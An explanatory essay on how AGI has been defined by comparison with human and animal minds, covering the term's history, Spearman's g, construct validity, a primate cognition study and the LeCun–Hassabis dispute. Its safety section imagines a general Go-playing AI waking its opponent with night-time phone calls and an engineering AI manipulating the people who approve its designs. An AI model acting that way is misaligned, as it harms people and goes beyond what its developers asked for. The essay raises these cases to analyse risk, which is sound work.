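# Defining artificial general intelligence by comparison with human and animal minds

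## What AGI, generality and comparative cognition mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with a broad range of abilities, usually judged against the human range. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Researchers disagree about how broad and how good a system's abilities must be, whether it must learn new things for itself, and how to test all this. Many of their definitions start from living minds. The idea is that humans learn far more kinds of things than other animals do, so a general machine should differ from ordinary software in roughly the same way. These definitions draw on psychology, where researchers have measured human intelligence for more than a century, and on comparative cognition, the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and solve problems.

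### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, defined advanced artificial general intelligence as machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. A system qualified if it could take over from human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain inside.

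The phrase spread from a different source, a book on approaches to powerful AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a few years later. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates it to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them.

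Gubrud used the human brain as the standard for AGI, while the book's definition emphasizes learning and makes no comparison with humans.

The term "artificial general intelligence" appealed partly to researchers who were dissatisfied with their field. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that some researchers felt AI had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess played by IBM's Deep Blue, and wanted to return to broadly capable machines. Mitchell notes that as robots continued to struggle with handling objects, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world and came to mean cognitive tasks, then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically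 valuable work.

### Breadth, difficulty and learning

The term "general intelligence" conflates three questions: how many kinds of task an agent can do, how hard those tasks are, and whether it can already do them or could learn to.

Suppose a restaurant has to choose between three cooks. A sushi specialist makes the best sushi in the city but cannot fry an egg. A home cook makes sixty different dishes passably. An apprentice has never cooked anything but can make any dish after watching someone else make it twice. Which cook is best depends on what the restaurant wants. The home cook has the most generality, meaning the range of tasks an agent can do. The specialist has the most capability, meaning the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, but only in making sushi. The apprentice has neither today but might overtake both of the others within a year.

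Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter wrote a well-known definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It favours generalists over specialists such as Deep Blue, which only played chess. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that this definition leaves out novelty. An agent can achieve many goals because it has practised each one, and they would call that achievement or expertise. On their view, a home cook who has practised sixty dishes can show intelligence only by cooking an unfamiliar one. They applied the same standard to the AI systems of early 2024 and found more evidence of expertise than of intelligence.

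A system can also be broad without performing at a human level. The home cook could be mediocre at all sixty dishes and still be the broadest cook in the room. GreaterWrong's *general intelligence*, a wiki article for readers interested in AI safety, warns against treating AGI as a synonym for "human-level AI" because a mind could be weaker than a human one and still learn a very wide variety of things. Goertzel also separates generality from degree of intelligence, and gave a formal definition of generality at a conference in 2010. He thinks "general" is a slightly unfortunate word, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and so will be general only to a degree.

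Kinds of task are hard to count because it is often unclear whether two tasks are of the same kind. Chicken soup and miso soup could count as two dishes or one, so if twelve of the home cook's sixty dishes are soups, the total may overstate his range. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, concedes the difficulty. It says that a more general intelligence can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but it offers no way to quantify environments and challenges, which a formal definition would need. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that general intelligence is a single unified capacity. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. On this view, an AI system may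 be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another.

### Studying minds without asking them questions

The simplest reason for AI researchers to read about animals is that, for most of the history of AI, living minds were the only examples of broad intelligence anyone could study. The other reason is the way animals are tested. Psychologists mostly explain tasks to people in words and often get words back, but researchers who test animals have to set up a situation in which what the animal does depends on what it knows.

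Western scrub jays hide food in many places and come back for it later. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed in 1998 that jays recovering their stores do not search for a perishable item, such as a worm, once enough time has passed for it to spoil. To do this, a bird has to keep track of what it hid, where, and how long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes this as evidence of "episodic-like" memory. The test requires no verbal report. The hard part is excluding other explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers usually do this by changing one feature of the situation at a time and seeing whether the animal's choices change too.

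The encyclopedia quotes Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who recommend this literature to AI researchers as "a compendium of well understood, nonlinguistic, intelligent behaviour". In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue for drawing on it because a nonhuman subject can fail a test designed for humans despite having the ability being tested, or pass without having it. People who study animals have been dealing with both errors for over a century.

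The analogy between AI systems and animals is limited. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that AI systems, unlike most animals, can explain, apologise and simulate empathy in fluent human language. An experimenter testing a language model therefore has to deal with its claims about abilities it may or may not have, a problem that doesn't arise with a jay. AI systems are also engineered, and their developers' choices about training, instructions, memory and tool access can change how they appear on a test in a way that has no close equivalent in birds.

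Comparative psychologists and AI researchers also tend to use tests for different purposes. Comparative psychologists want to know how an animal does what it does, and the primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call warn that very different mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour. Many definitions of AGI leave out mechanism. Burnell and colleagues do so deliberately, so that their framework doesn't favour any particular way of building AI. This is reasonable if the aim is to record what a system can do now, but it is riskier as a basis for prediction, because two systems that do equally well on one task by different mechanisms may do differently on a new one.

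### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists already had a technical meaning for "general intelligence" long before AI existed. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' standing in different school subjects. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of marks go together: 0 means no straight-line relation between them, and 1 means that either mark predicts the other exactly. Four of his subjects correlated like this:

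| | Classics | French | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.83 | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Every correlation is positive. Pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little obvious content in common, as with mathematics and French.

The simplest model of this pattern treats each mark as the sum of a part specific to the subject and a part that comes from a factor all the subjects share, which Spearman called the general factor, or *g*. Each subject has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, one factor reproduces the correlations of French with English and Classics rather well. French has a loading of 0.882 and English one of 0.803, so the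 model predicts a correlation of 0.71 between them, and the observed value is 0.67. Classics has a loading of 0.958, so its predicted correlation with French is 0.84, and the observed value is 0.83.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, the spread in one set of marks, that the other set accounts for. English and French marks have a correlation of 0.67, which squares to about 0.45, so English marks account for about 45% of the variance in French marks. GreaterWrong's article uses the same example but mistakenly gives the figure as 67%. The general factor accounts for more of the variance in French marks, about 78%, because its correlation with them is 0.882, which squares to about 0.78.

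In *General Intelligence*, Spearman left the nature of *g* for later work. He wrote that a correlation too large for chance indicates "something common to both series", and gave the example of two people whose fortunes rise and fall together because they own shares in the same stock. His critic Godfrey Thomson later showed that the same correlations could arise without a single general ability. If the mind has many small independent abilities and every test draws on a large sample of them, any two tests will draw on some of the same abilities, so their marks will correlate. For example, roasting a chicken and baking a cake both require managing an oven and following a recipe, so skill at one should go with skill at the other even if there is no general cooking ability.

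Goertzel considers the echo of *g* a strength of the name AGI. GreaterWrong's article treats *g* as largely irrelevant, and its logic is right, because *g* describes differences between members of a group. If every pupil in a school had identical marks, there would be no correlations and so no *g*, however much they had all learned. The article gives the example of someone trying to build the first aeroplane, who should ask how birds fly at all and has little use for a score that ranks pigeons by how well they fly. Researchers have also looked for general factors in animals, both within and across species, and the comparison across species is closer to what people mean by AGI.

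### From a definition to a test

An operational definition states which observations would satisfy it. For example, the abstract idea of a good cook could be defined operationally as someone whose food gets an average of seven out of ten from five tasters, on twelve randomly chosen dishes cooked in an unfamiliar kitchen. Two restaurants that used this definition would mostly agree on whom to hire.

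Gignac and Szodorai do the same for intelligence. They define human intelligence abstractly as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perception and thought. In their operational definition, the goal becomes a standardised task that is new to the person, with the same instructions for everyone and answers that can be checked against an agreed key. For an artificial system, they change only the means, from perception and thought to computation. They dismiss the most common definition of AI, the ability to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, because it is circular, leaving human intelligence undefined, and gives a tester nothing to measure.

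A test can be precise and still measure the wrong ability. Suppose the restaurant replaces its tastings with a multiple-choice exam on recipes. The marking is quick and consistent, but a food critic who has never cooked gets the top score, because the exam measures something other than the ability to cook. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The "construct" is the ability itself, which nobody can observe directly and testers have to infer from performance.

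Testers have two standard checks, both dating back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains them using tests of mathematical reasoning. If the tests all measure that ability, a model's scores on them should broadly agree, which is called convergent validity. The pattern of scores should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Spearman's table suggests why the second check matters. When all the scores correlate with one another, agreement among the mathematics tests is weak evidence that they measure mathematics in particular.

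An AI model may have seen a test's questions and answers in its training data, a problem that school examiners meet less often. Mitchell objects to giving models the bar exam because a high score could come from repeating training material rather than from flexible ability, and because a machine that matches a human's score may not be able to do what the human could. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, concludes that low construct validity can make a high score irrelevant or misleading, and calls for better ways of showing that a new benchmark measures what its makers intend.

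### Why safety researchers care

A cook who can make beef stew can also make lamb stew, because the work is so similar that it would be hard to find someone who could do only one. Being able to make beef stew is much weaker evidence that the same person can make sushi.

GreaterWrong's article frames much of the disagreement about AI safety as disagreement over distances of this kind. It imagines someone proposing to build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad ones, and compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. A developer would have to add special machinery to keep the skills apart, and if that machinery failed, the AI would have the unwanted skill. The article also mocks the opposite extreme. Playing noughts and crosses doesn't require a general mind, and programmers built a specialised system that plays Go at a superhuman level, which some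 people had expected to require general AI.

The serious proposals fall in between. A system that only makes predictions might stay well short of one that acts on its own, and a superhumanly good engineer might remain poor at modelling human psychology. Whether this is possible depends on how far different problems break down into the same underlying work, and on whether a general method of solving them is easier to build than a specialised one. Someone who thinks most problems share most of their underlying work will expect dangerous skills to arrive soon after useful ones, and will put little trust in a plan that relies on keeping a system narrow.

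*CogGym* (2026) provides some evidence about these distances in current models. It compares 50 language models with human participants on 258 experiments about commonsense reasoning. Larger and newer models reproduced human judgments better, but the improvement was considerably slower than on mathematics and coding benchmarks. On experiments in text, the best fit between model and human answers was an R² of 0.59 (a share of variance, like the 45% above), compared with 0.93 for agreement among the human answers. However, *CogGym* measures resemblance to people, and a model could reason soundly about everyday life while answering differently from the participants. Results like these are suggestive at best for a developer who wants an AI that can design bridges but can't manipulate the people who approve them. There is no theory for calculating how far apart those two skills are, so the developer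 has to build the system and test it for both.

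## Bees, beavers, chimpanzees and humans: general intelligence as the difference between species

Humans are the one precedent for expecting an AI's skills to arrive together. They do a huge number of things that none of their distant ancestors did and that other animals mostly don't do. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, use bees and beavers to illustrate the difference. Bees build hives and beavers build dams. Neither can learn to build what the other does, but a human can learn to build both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the AI of the time lacked this generality, as does every species except *Homo sapiens*. Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts.

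The fullest version of the argument is GreaterWrong's article on general intelligence, which is also on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky very probably wrote it, because *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short companion entry he edited in 2017, has the same example in almost the same words. In both entries, the human copies the animals and also imagines a dam with a honeycomb structure.

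### The observation

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, according to the article, and have brains only about three times as large. Yet they seem far better at learning new kinds of things. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives an example from travel. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep in the sea, but each would die in the other's environment. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although evolution never selected their ancestors for either. No one is born knowing how to build a submarine, so people must have learned how.

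The comparison is right about bees. The biologist Ming-Xian Yang, quoted in *Asian and European Honeybees Use Ancestors*, describes comb-building in a dark hive with "no leader and no blueprint", where every bee has to work by herself. But other animals can learn too. Mice can learn their way through a maze, and some apes pass on habits socially, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky overstate the difference when they call the human ability to learn by watching unique among living things. The defensible claim is that humans can learn many more kinds of things than other animals can, and combine what they learn more effectively.

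### The captain and the smith

The next step is to infer that something underlies this breadth. GreaterWrong's article imagines an ancient Greek who compares a ship's captain with a smith. Ships and anvils have little in common, and he can't learn much about one from knowing about the other. Fighting with a spear and with a sword and shield also look like separate skills. So the Greek would probably conclude that people have many unrelated abilities.

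But humans are better than chimpanzees at learning all four. The article infers that the tasks share some of their mental work, since evolution didn't prepare humans separately for shipbuilding and metalwork, and it would otherwise be a strange coincidence that humans are better at both. All four might involve breaking a long job into stages and the stages into smaller steps, which the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could handle. All four also require someone to correct a movement while making it, which the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, could handle. A species that got better at these two kinds of work would get better at both captaincy and smithing, without needing an instinct for either.

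The article calls this example a great oversimplification, and its hypothesis is less specific. It proposes that humans have some set of new mental procedures, improved old ones, larger brains and other resources, which together help with problems that recur across many tasks. The set could have two members or two hundred. This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but it also avoids an objection that Thomson's work on *g* might suggest, because many small abilities, each useful in many tasks, would support the argument as well as one big one.

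A further argument is that people underestimate how much tasks have in common. The Greek easily saw the differences between ships and anvils, but he would have needed neuroscience to see the similarities. We still don't fully understand how human brains learn so many things, so there are presumably more similarities to find, and we should allow for them now. This argument is reasonable about the Greek but weaker about future discoveries, because neuroscience could also find specialised machinery behind tasks that look alike, and the argument gives no way to estimate how much of each to expect. The article itself warns that diagnosing other people's biases doesn't establish facts about the world.

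### The Go player and the phone call

Under the fuller definition in GreaterWrong's article, a general intelligence can both learn to model many domains and make plans that span several of them. An earlier version of the Alignment Forum's entry gives Yudkowsky's shorter definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering events towards a preferred outcome.

The article's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo chose moves that made a winning board more likely. Telephoning Lee in the middle of the night, so that he was tired when he played the next day, would also have made a winning board more likely. AlphaGo could never have found this plan, because it could represent only legal Go moves.

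A general AI with the same goal might pursue it by waking its opponent with phone calls. It would first have to discover that its opponent was human, that humans play worse when they are short of sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. An AI that understood phones but not sleep would have no reason to make the call. The outcome of a real game depends on the players' health, the electricity supply and thousands of other things besides the moves, so a system that understands more domains has more ways to influence the outcome.

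An examiner could roughly test this part of the definition by setting a goal that requires knowledge of more than one subject and seeing whether the agent combines what it knows. This part also makes the definition relevant to safety. A developer who asked for a Go player would presumably not want it to make the phone call, and nobody needed to forbid AlphaGo from doing so.

### Why *g* and "human-level" are the wrong targets

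The species argument is about an ability that nearly all people have and chimpanzees lack. This ability is different from Spearman's *g*, which ranks people against one another, much as a flying score ranks pigeons.

The article counts *g* as weak evidence for general intelligence, along with the career of John von Neumann, who outproduced his colleagues in several disciplines at once. It gives much more weight to the comparison between species, which it takes as a hint that a species able to land probes on Mars will also be able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only one species has done either, and anything else peculiar to humans, such as writing or large populations, would fit it equally well. Testing many species and looking for a common factor in the results would avoid this problem.

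Human evolution gives a reason to separate "general" from "human-level" intelligence. Natural selection added to an existing primate, so people have whatever makes them general plus inherited abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. An engineer could leave those abilities out, and the resulting mind might be weaker than a human one but still general. An AI could also be more general than humans. People write programs with brains that evolved for other purposes, whereas the article describes a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code to give itself a special aptitude for programming. Human intelligence therefore need not be the upper limit of generality or the minimum required for it.

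### Chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-olds

This assumes that humans have a broad mental advantage over other apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a version of that assumption in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children who could talk but were years away from reading or school arithmetic. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up around people, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

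The Primate Cognition Test Battery has 16 tasks and took each subject three to five hours. Ten tasks concern the physical world. In one, an experimenter hides a reward under a cup and moves the cups around, and the subject has to point to the right one. In another, the subject has to use a stick to pull in a reward that is out of reach. The six social tasks include following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying and failing to do, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

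Herrmann and colleagues tested two competing predictions. If humans simply have more general intelligence, including better memory and faster learning, the children should be ahead by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from and communicating with other people, the children should be ahead only on the social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

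| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (others' goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high as the chimpanzees on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. Subjects could get some answers right by guessing in most of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social tasks, so the physical and social percentages aren't comparable. Species can still be compared on the same tasks, because every subject had the same chance of guessing correctly.

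The tie on physical tasks in the table depends on the result of one task. The children clearly beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, for example by 85% to 61% at finding a reward from the noise it made. On the fourth, using the stick, 23% of children succeeded, compared with 74% of chimpanzees. That task had only one trial but counted as much as a task with fifteen. Without it, the children would score about 80% on causality against the chimpanzees' 63%, and would lead on physical tasks overall by about 73% to 67%.

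The social result also depends heavily on one short task. Social learning had three trials and made up a third of the social score. Leaving it out would cut the children's lead over the chimpanzees from 38 percentage points to about 20. Dropping tasks after seeing the results is a bad way to reach a conclusion, and retrieving food with a stick is a fair test of an ape. But leaving tasks out shows how much the results depend on which ones are chosen. The children keep a large social advantage, although they no longer tie exactly with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks.

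Herrmann and colleagues noticed the causality scores too, and alternatively suggested that humans might be distinguished by an ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to what GreaterWrong's article describes than a purely social talent.

Another worry is that humans designed and administered the battery. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between using a human partner and using another ape. They also measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness didn't predict social scores for the children or the apes, so it is less likely that the apes did badly because the setting put them off.

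The study counts heavily against the idea that humans are apes with every mental ability increased by the same amount. The species argument in GreaterWrong's article doesn't depend on that idea, because it concerns how many domains a creature can eventually learn. The battery measured what toddlers could do with cups and sticks over a few days, and none of the tasks involved learning a new trade. A toddler who ties with a ten-year-old chimpanzee may still have a lot left to learn. The study does, however, challenge the explanation for that later learning.

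### Culture as the source of human breadth

Herrmann and colleagues call their own explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They propose that young children have a special talent for learning from other people and use it to acquire most of what later sets humans apart. Children learn language from the people around them, practical skills from experts and, in many societies, writing and mathematics in school. Each generation can add to what it inherits. On this account, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

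The children's number skills are consistent with this view, since children who had not yet had any schooling did about as well as the apes. Herrmann and colleagues also cite a study of how children keep track of locations. Young children had preferences similar to those of great apes, while older children followed the habits of their culture.

This explanation weakens the inference about the captain and the smith. Perhaps the two trades share little mental work, and humans are good at both because each man had a master to learn from. A cook who inherits three thousand recipes can make many dishes without being great at inventing them. If human breadth came about this way, much of it would be explained by a narrow talent for learning from others and a very long record of what others had found out.

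*Disjunctive AI scenarios individual or collective takeoff* contains a stronger form of the view, that an isolated human is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee. It also contains the obvious reply that humans can learn language, while there is no recorded case of a chimpanzee doing so. Culture can't be the whole explanation, because something has to make a creature able to absorb it. Living near people who know things is evidently not enough, since the apes in the study had lived among humans for much of their lives, yet the chimpanzees solved only 10% of the problems that someone had just shown them how to solve.

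Something in human brains therefore still needs explaining, and a talent for culture would belong to the unknown set of factors in GreaterWrong's article. The apprentice also has to do the job once the master has left, which takes planning and control of movement as well as attention to the master. Both accounts can therefore be partly right, but they lead to different tests. If breadth comes from working things out, a tester should give an agent an unfamiliar problem and no help. If it comes mainly from learning from others, the tester should provide a demonstration or a manual and see how much the agent can do with it. An agent could do well on one test and badly on the other, and the definition doesn't specify which result should count.

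### How many domains are enough

The definition also depends on counting domains, and GreaterWrong's article has no rule for doing so. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees changes with the method of counting. In the primate study, the children beat the chimpanzees on three of the six groups of tasks and tied on the other three. On the 16 individual tasks, they won nine, lost three and tied four. If the domains were university departments, humans would win all of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that this problem is permanent because general intelligence can't be reduced in any non-arbitrary way. In practice, whoever draws up the list of tasks makes the arbitrary choice.

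The article also doesn't specify how much more general than a chimpanzee a machine has to be. Its phrase "significantly more generally applicable" clearly fits humans, who have built space probes, but is little help with borderline cases. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website treats generality as a matter of degree and gives the methods behind AlphaGo as an intermediate case. Variants of those methods also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games, so they were more general than Deep Blue's, but they couldn't have gone out to buy milk. It is unclear whether they were more general than a chimpanzee, because there is no agreed way to weigh a program's ability to play Go against a chimpanzee's ability to find fruit.

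The article concedes that humans are not perfectly general, and some critics deny that they are general at all. The comparison with chimpanzees can still hold if those critics are right, because it only requires humans to be more general than chimpanzees. It is less useful for deciding when a machine counts as generally intelligent.

### Blue cars, red cars and the distance between abilities

The argument's most practical use is estimating how close one ability is to another. In GreaterWrong's article, an imagined speaker defends a proposal for an AI that drives only blue cars. He doesn't believe in "general car-driving intelligence". He says that blue cars and red cars are different objects on different journeys, and that a specialist in blue cars would surely be more efficient.

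Nobody can list in advance every situation that a blue car will meet. To drive one reliably, the AI has to cope with unfamiliar roads and other drivers' mistakes, and anything that can cope with those can also drive a red car. The two tasks overlap because the AI has to handle cases that the developer didn't foresee. If the blue car only had to follow one fixed track, the developer could store the steering movements for that track, but those movements might be useless anywhere else.

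The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website draws the same distinction between two human drivers. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but only Beth can find her way to a new address. Someone who watched them both drive to the hardware store might not notice any difference. Similarly, a test of what an AI already does can fail to show how close it is to doing something else.

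Several proposals for safer AI depend on that distance being large. One is to build a system that only writes plans, which humans then carry out. Another is to build assistants that work only with a human involved, in the hope that the same technology won't readily extend to systems that act alone. Both could work if planning and assisting require much less ability than acting independently. If they require nearly the same abilities, a developer who builds a planner or an assistant has already built most of the dangerous system, and safety depends on the missing part.

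Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, takes the extreme position that a system either has generality or doesn't, so no system could be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. The evidence from apes doesn't support such a sharp divide. Herrmann and colleagues found that children matched chimpanzees in one domain and far outperformed them in another, which is at least a reminder that evolved minds can be lopsided. Engineered minds might be more or less lopsided than evolved ones.

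People who put more weight on general intelligence also tend to expect faster progress once AI systems can improve themselves. If many skills depend on the same underlying work, improving that work improves all of them at once. According to GreaterWrong's article, someone can hold one belief without the other. An AI could overtake humans by running much faster or sharing information among many machines, without having a better general method of thinking.

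Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers designing a general AI could not list every situation it might face, so they would need some reason to trust it in situations that neither they nor its users had thought of. The designers of a nuclear reactor can list the things that might go wrong, such as a stuck valve or a failed computer, and prepare for each, because the reactor stays within a setting they understand. Humans, by contrast, walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had ever had to deal with a vacuum, and a list of situations drawn from ancestral life would have left that out.

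## The claim that human intelligence is not general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that human intelligence is broad enough to serve as a model of generality, as the comparison between species assumes. They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks their ancestors needed to survive, and feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had been making this argument for years. In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

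Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any job, from plumbing to medicine. The paper calls both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

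### Walking, chess and echolocation

Part of the evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with many tasks people find easy, such as walking, and do well at some that people find hard, such as chess. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on moving around, not on playing chess, so walking feels effortless even though it requires difficult computation. If they are right, how easy a task feels to people is a poor guide to how difficult it is to compute.

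Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is far better than other people, but computers beat him easily, and programs that can do so are no longer particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun says people play worse than computers because they don't have enough memory to search through large numbers of possible moves.

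This is a good argument about capability but a weak one about generality. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well humans play chess, which has little to do with how many kinds of things they can learn. The program that beats him might be unable to do anything else. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses chess to make the opposite point. If someone changed the rules, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

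Echolocation, the ability of bats and some other animals to locate objects by their echoes, is better evidence, because humans can't do this kind of task at a high level. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, though much less precisely than a bat. Engineers have also built sonar, so whether echolocation counts as a human blind spot depends on whether people may use equipment. The same question arose with submarines, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't settle it.

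### A million nerve fibres

The most ambitious part of the case concerns the number of possible tasks. LeCun explains it in an earlier interview, *Yann LeCun* (AI Podcast Clips). The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose that each fibre carries either a 1 or a 0 at any moment, and that the brain has to answer yes or no to each pattern it receives. A rule that assigns an answer to every pattern is called a Boolean function. The question is how many of these functions a brain could learn.

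With two fibres there are four patterns, and each pattern can get either answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Three fibres give eight patterns and 256 rules. Ten fibres give more rules than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a million fibres, the number of patterns has 301,030 digits, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of patterns. LeCun concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

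The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical device. Almost none of these rules has a description much shorter than a full table of its answers, and no computer could store a table with that many rows. A chimpanzee, a person and the largest data centre can all represent only a negligible share of the possible rules. Nothing is general in this sense, so the argument is no evidence that humans are less general than something else. LeCun agrees in the interview that people are general with respect to "all the things we can imagine", which he considers a very small part of what is possible.

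LeCun also has a thought experiment that does reveal a human specialisation. In it, a device over your eyes shuffles the points of the image, always in the same way. All the information is still there, but LeCun argues that your visual cortex could never learn to use it, because its wiring depends on neighbouring points in the world arriving close together. A learning program without this built-in assumption would do equally well with or without the shuffling. The limitation is much less serious for a person with a computer, who could compare many shuffled pictures to find which points usually have similar colours, and so work out which were originally neighbours.

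### Hassabis's reply

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought this was true of human brains and large AI foundation models because both are "approximate Turing Machines".

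A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape. A real device is Turing-complete if it could do the same with unlimited memory.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused the two ideas. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean being able to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. They think humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they don't consider obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

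They are right that Turing completeness is the wrong standard. A cheap programmable calculator with unlimited memory would meet it, but nobody thinks the calculator is generally intelligent. It can run any program someone else has written, but Hassabis was talking about learning, which involves finding the program.

Even learning is too easy a test if there is no time limit. A very simple machine could try every possible program in turn until one worked. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Legg and Hutter likewise note that solving a problem eventually, by trying vast numbers of solutions, might not require much intelligence. The difference between a human and the calculator is how much the human can learn in a lifetime, which Turing completeness does not measure.

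Hassabis had a better argument. He found it remarkable that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that human intelligence is broad even when time and memory are limited. His argument is close to the one from bees and beavers, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to learn everything.

### Two axes and three criteria

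Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The other is scope, which has four values. The table places each example definition according to the paper's description of it.

| Scope | The same scope for a cook | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything | Every possible dish | Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in all computable environments (do) |
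| Anything important | Every dish worth eating | Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal (learn) |
| Anything humans can do | Every dish people can cook | Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (do) |
| Anything important that humans can do | Every dish people can cook that is worth eating | OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work (do) |

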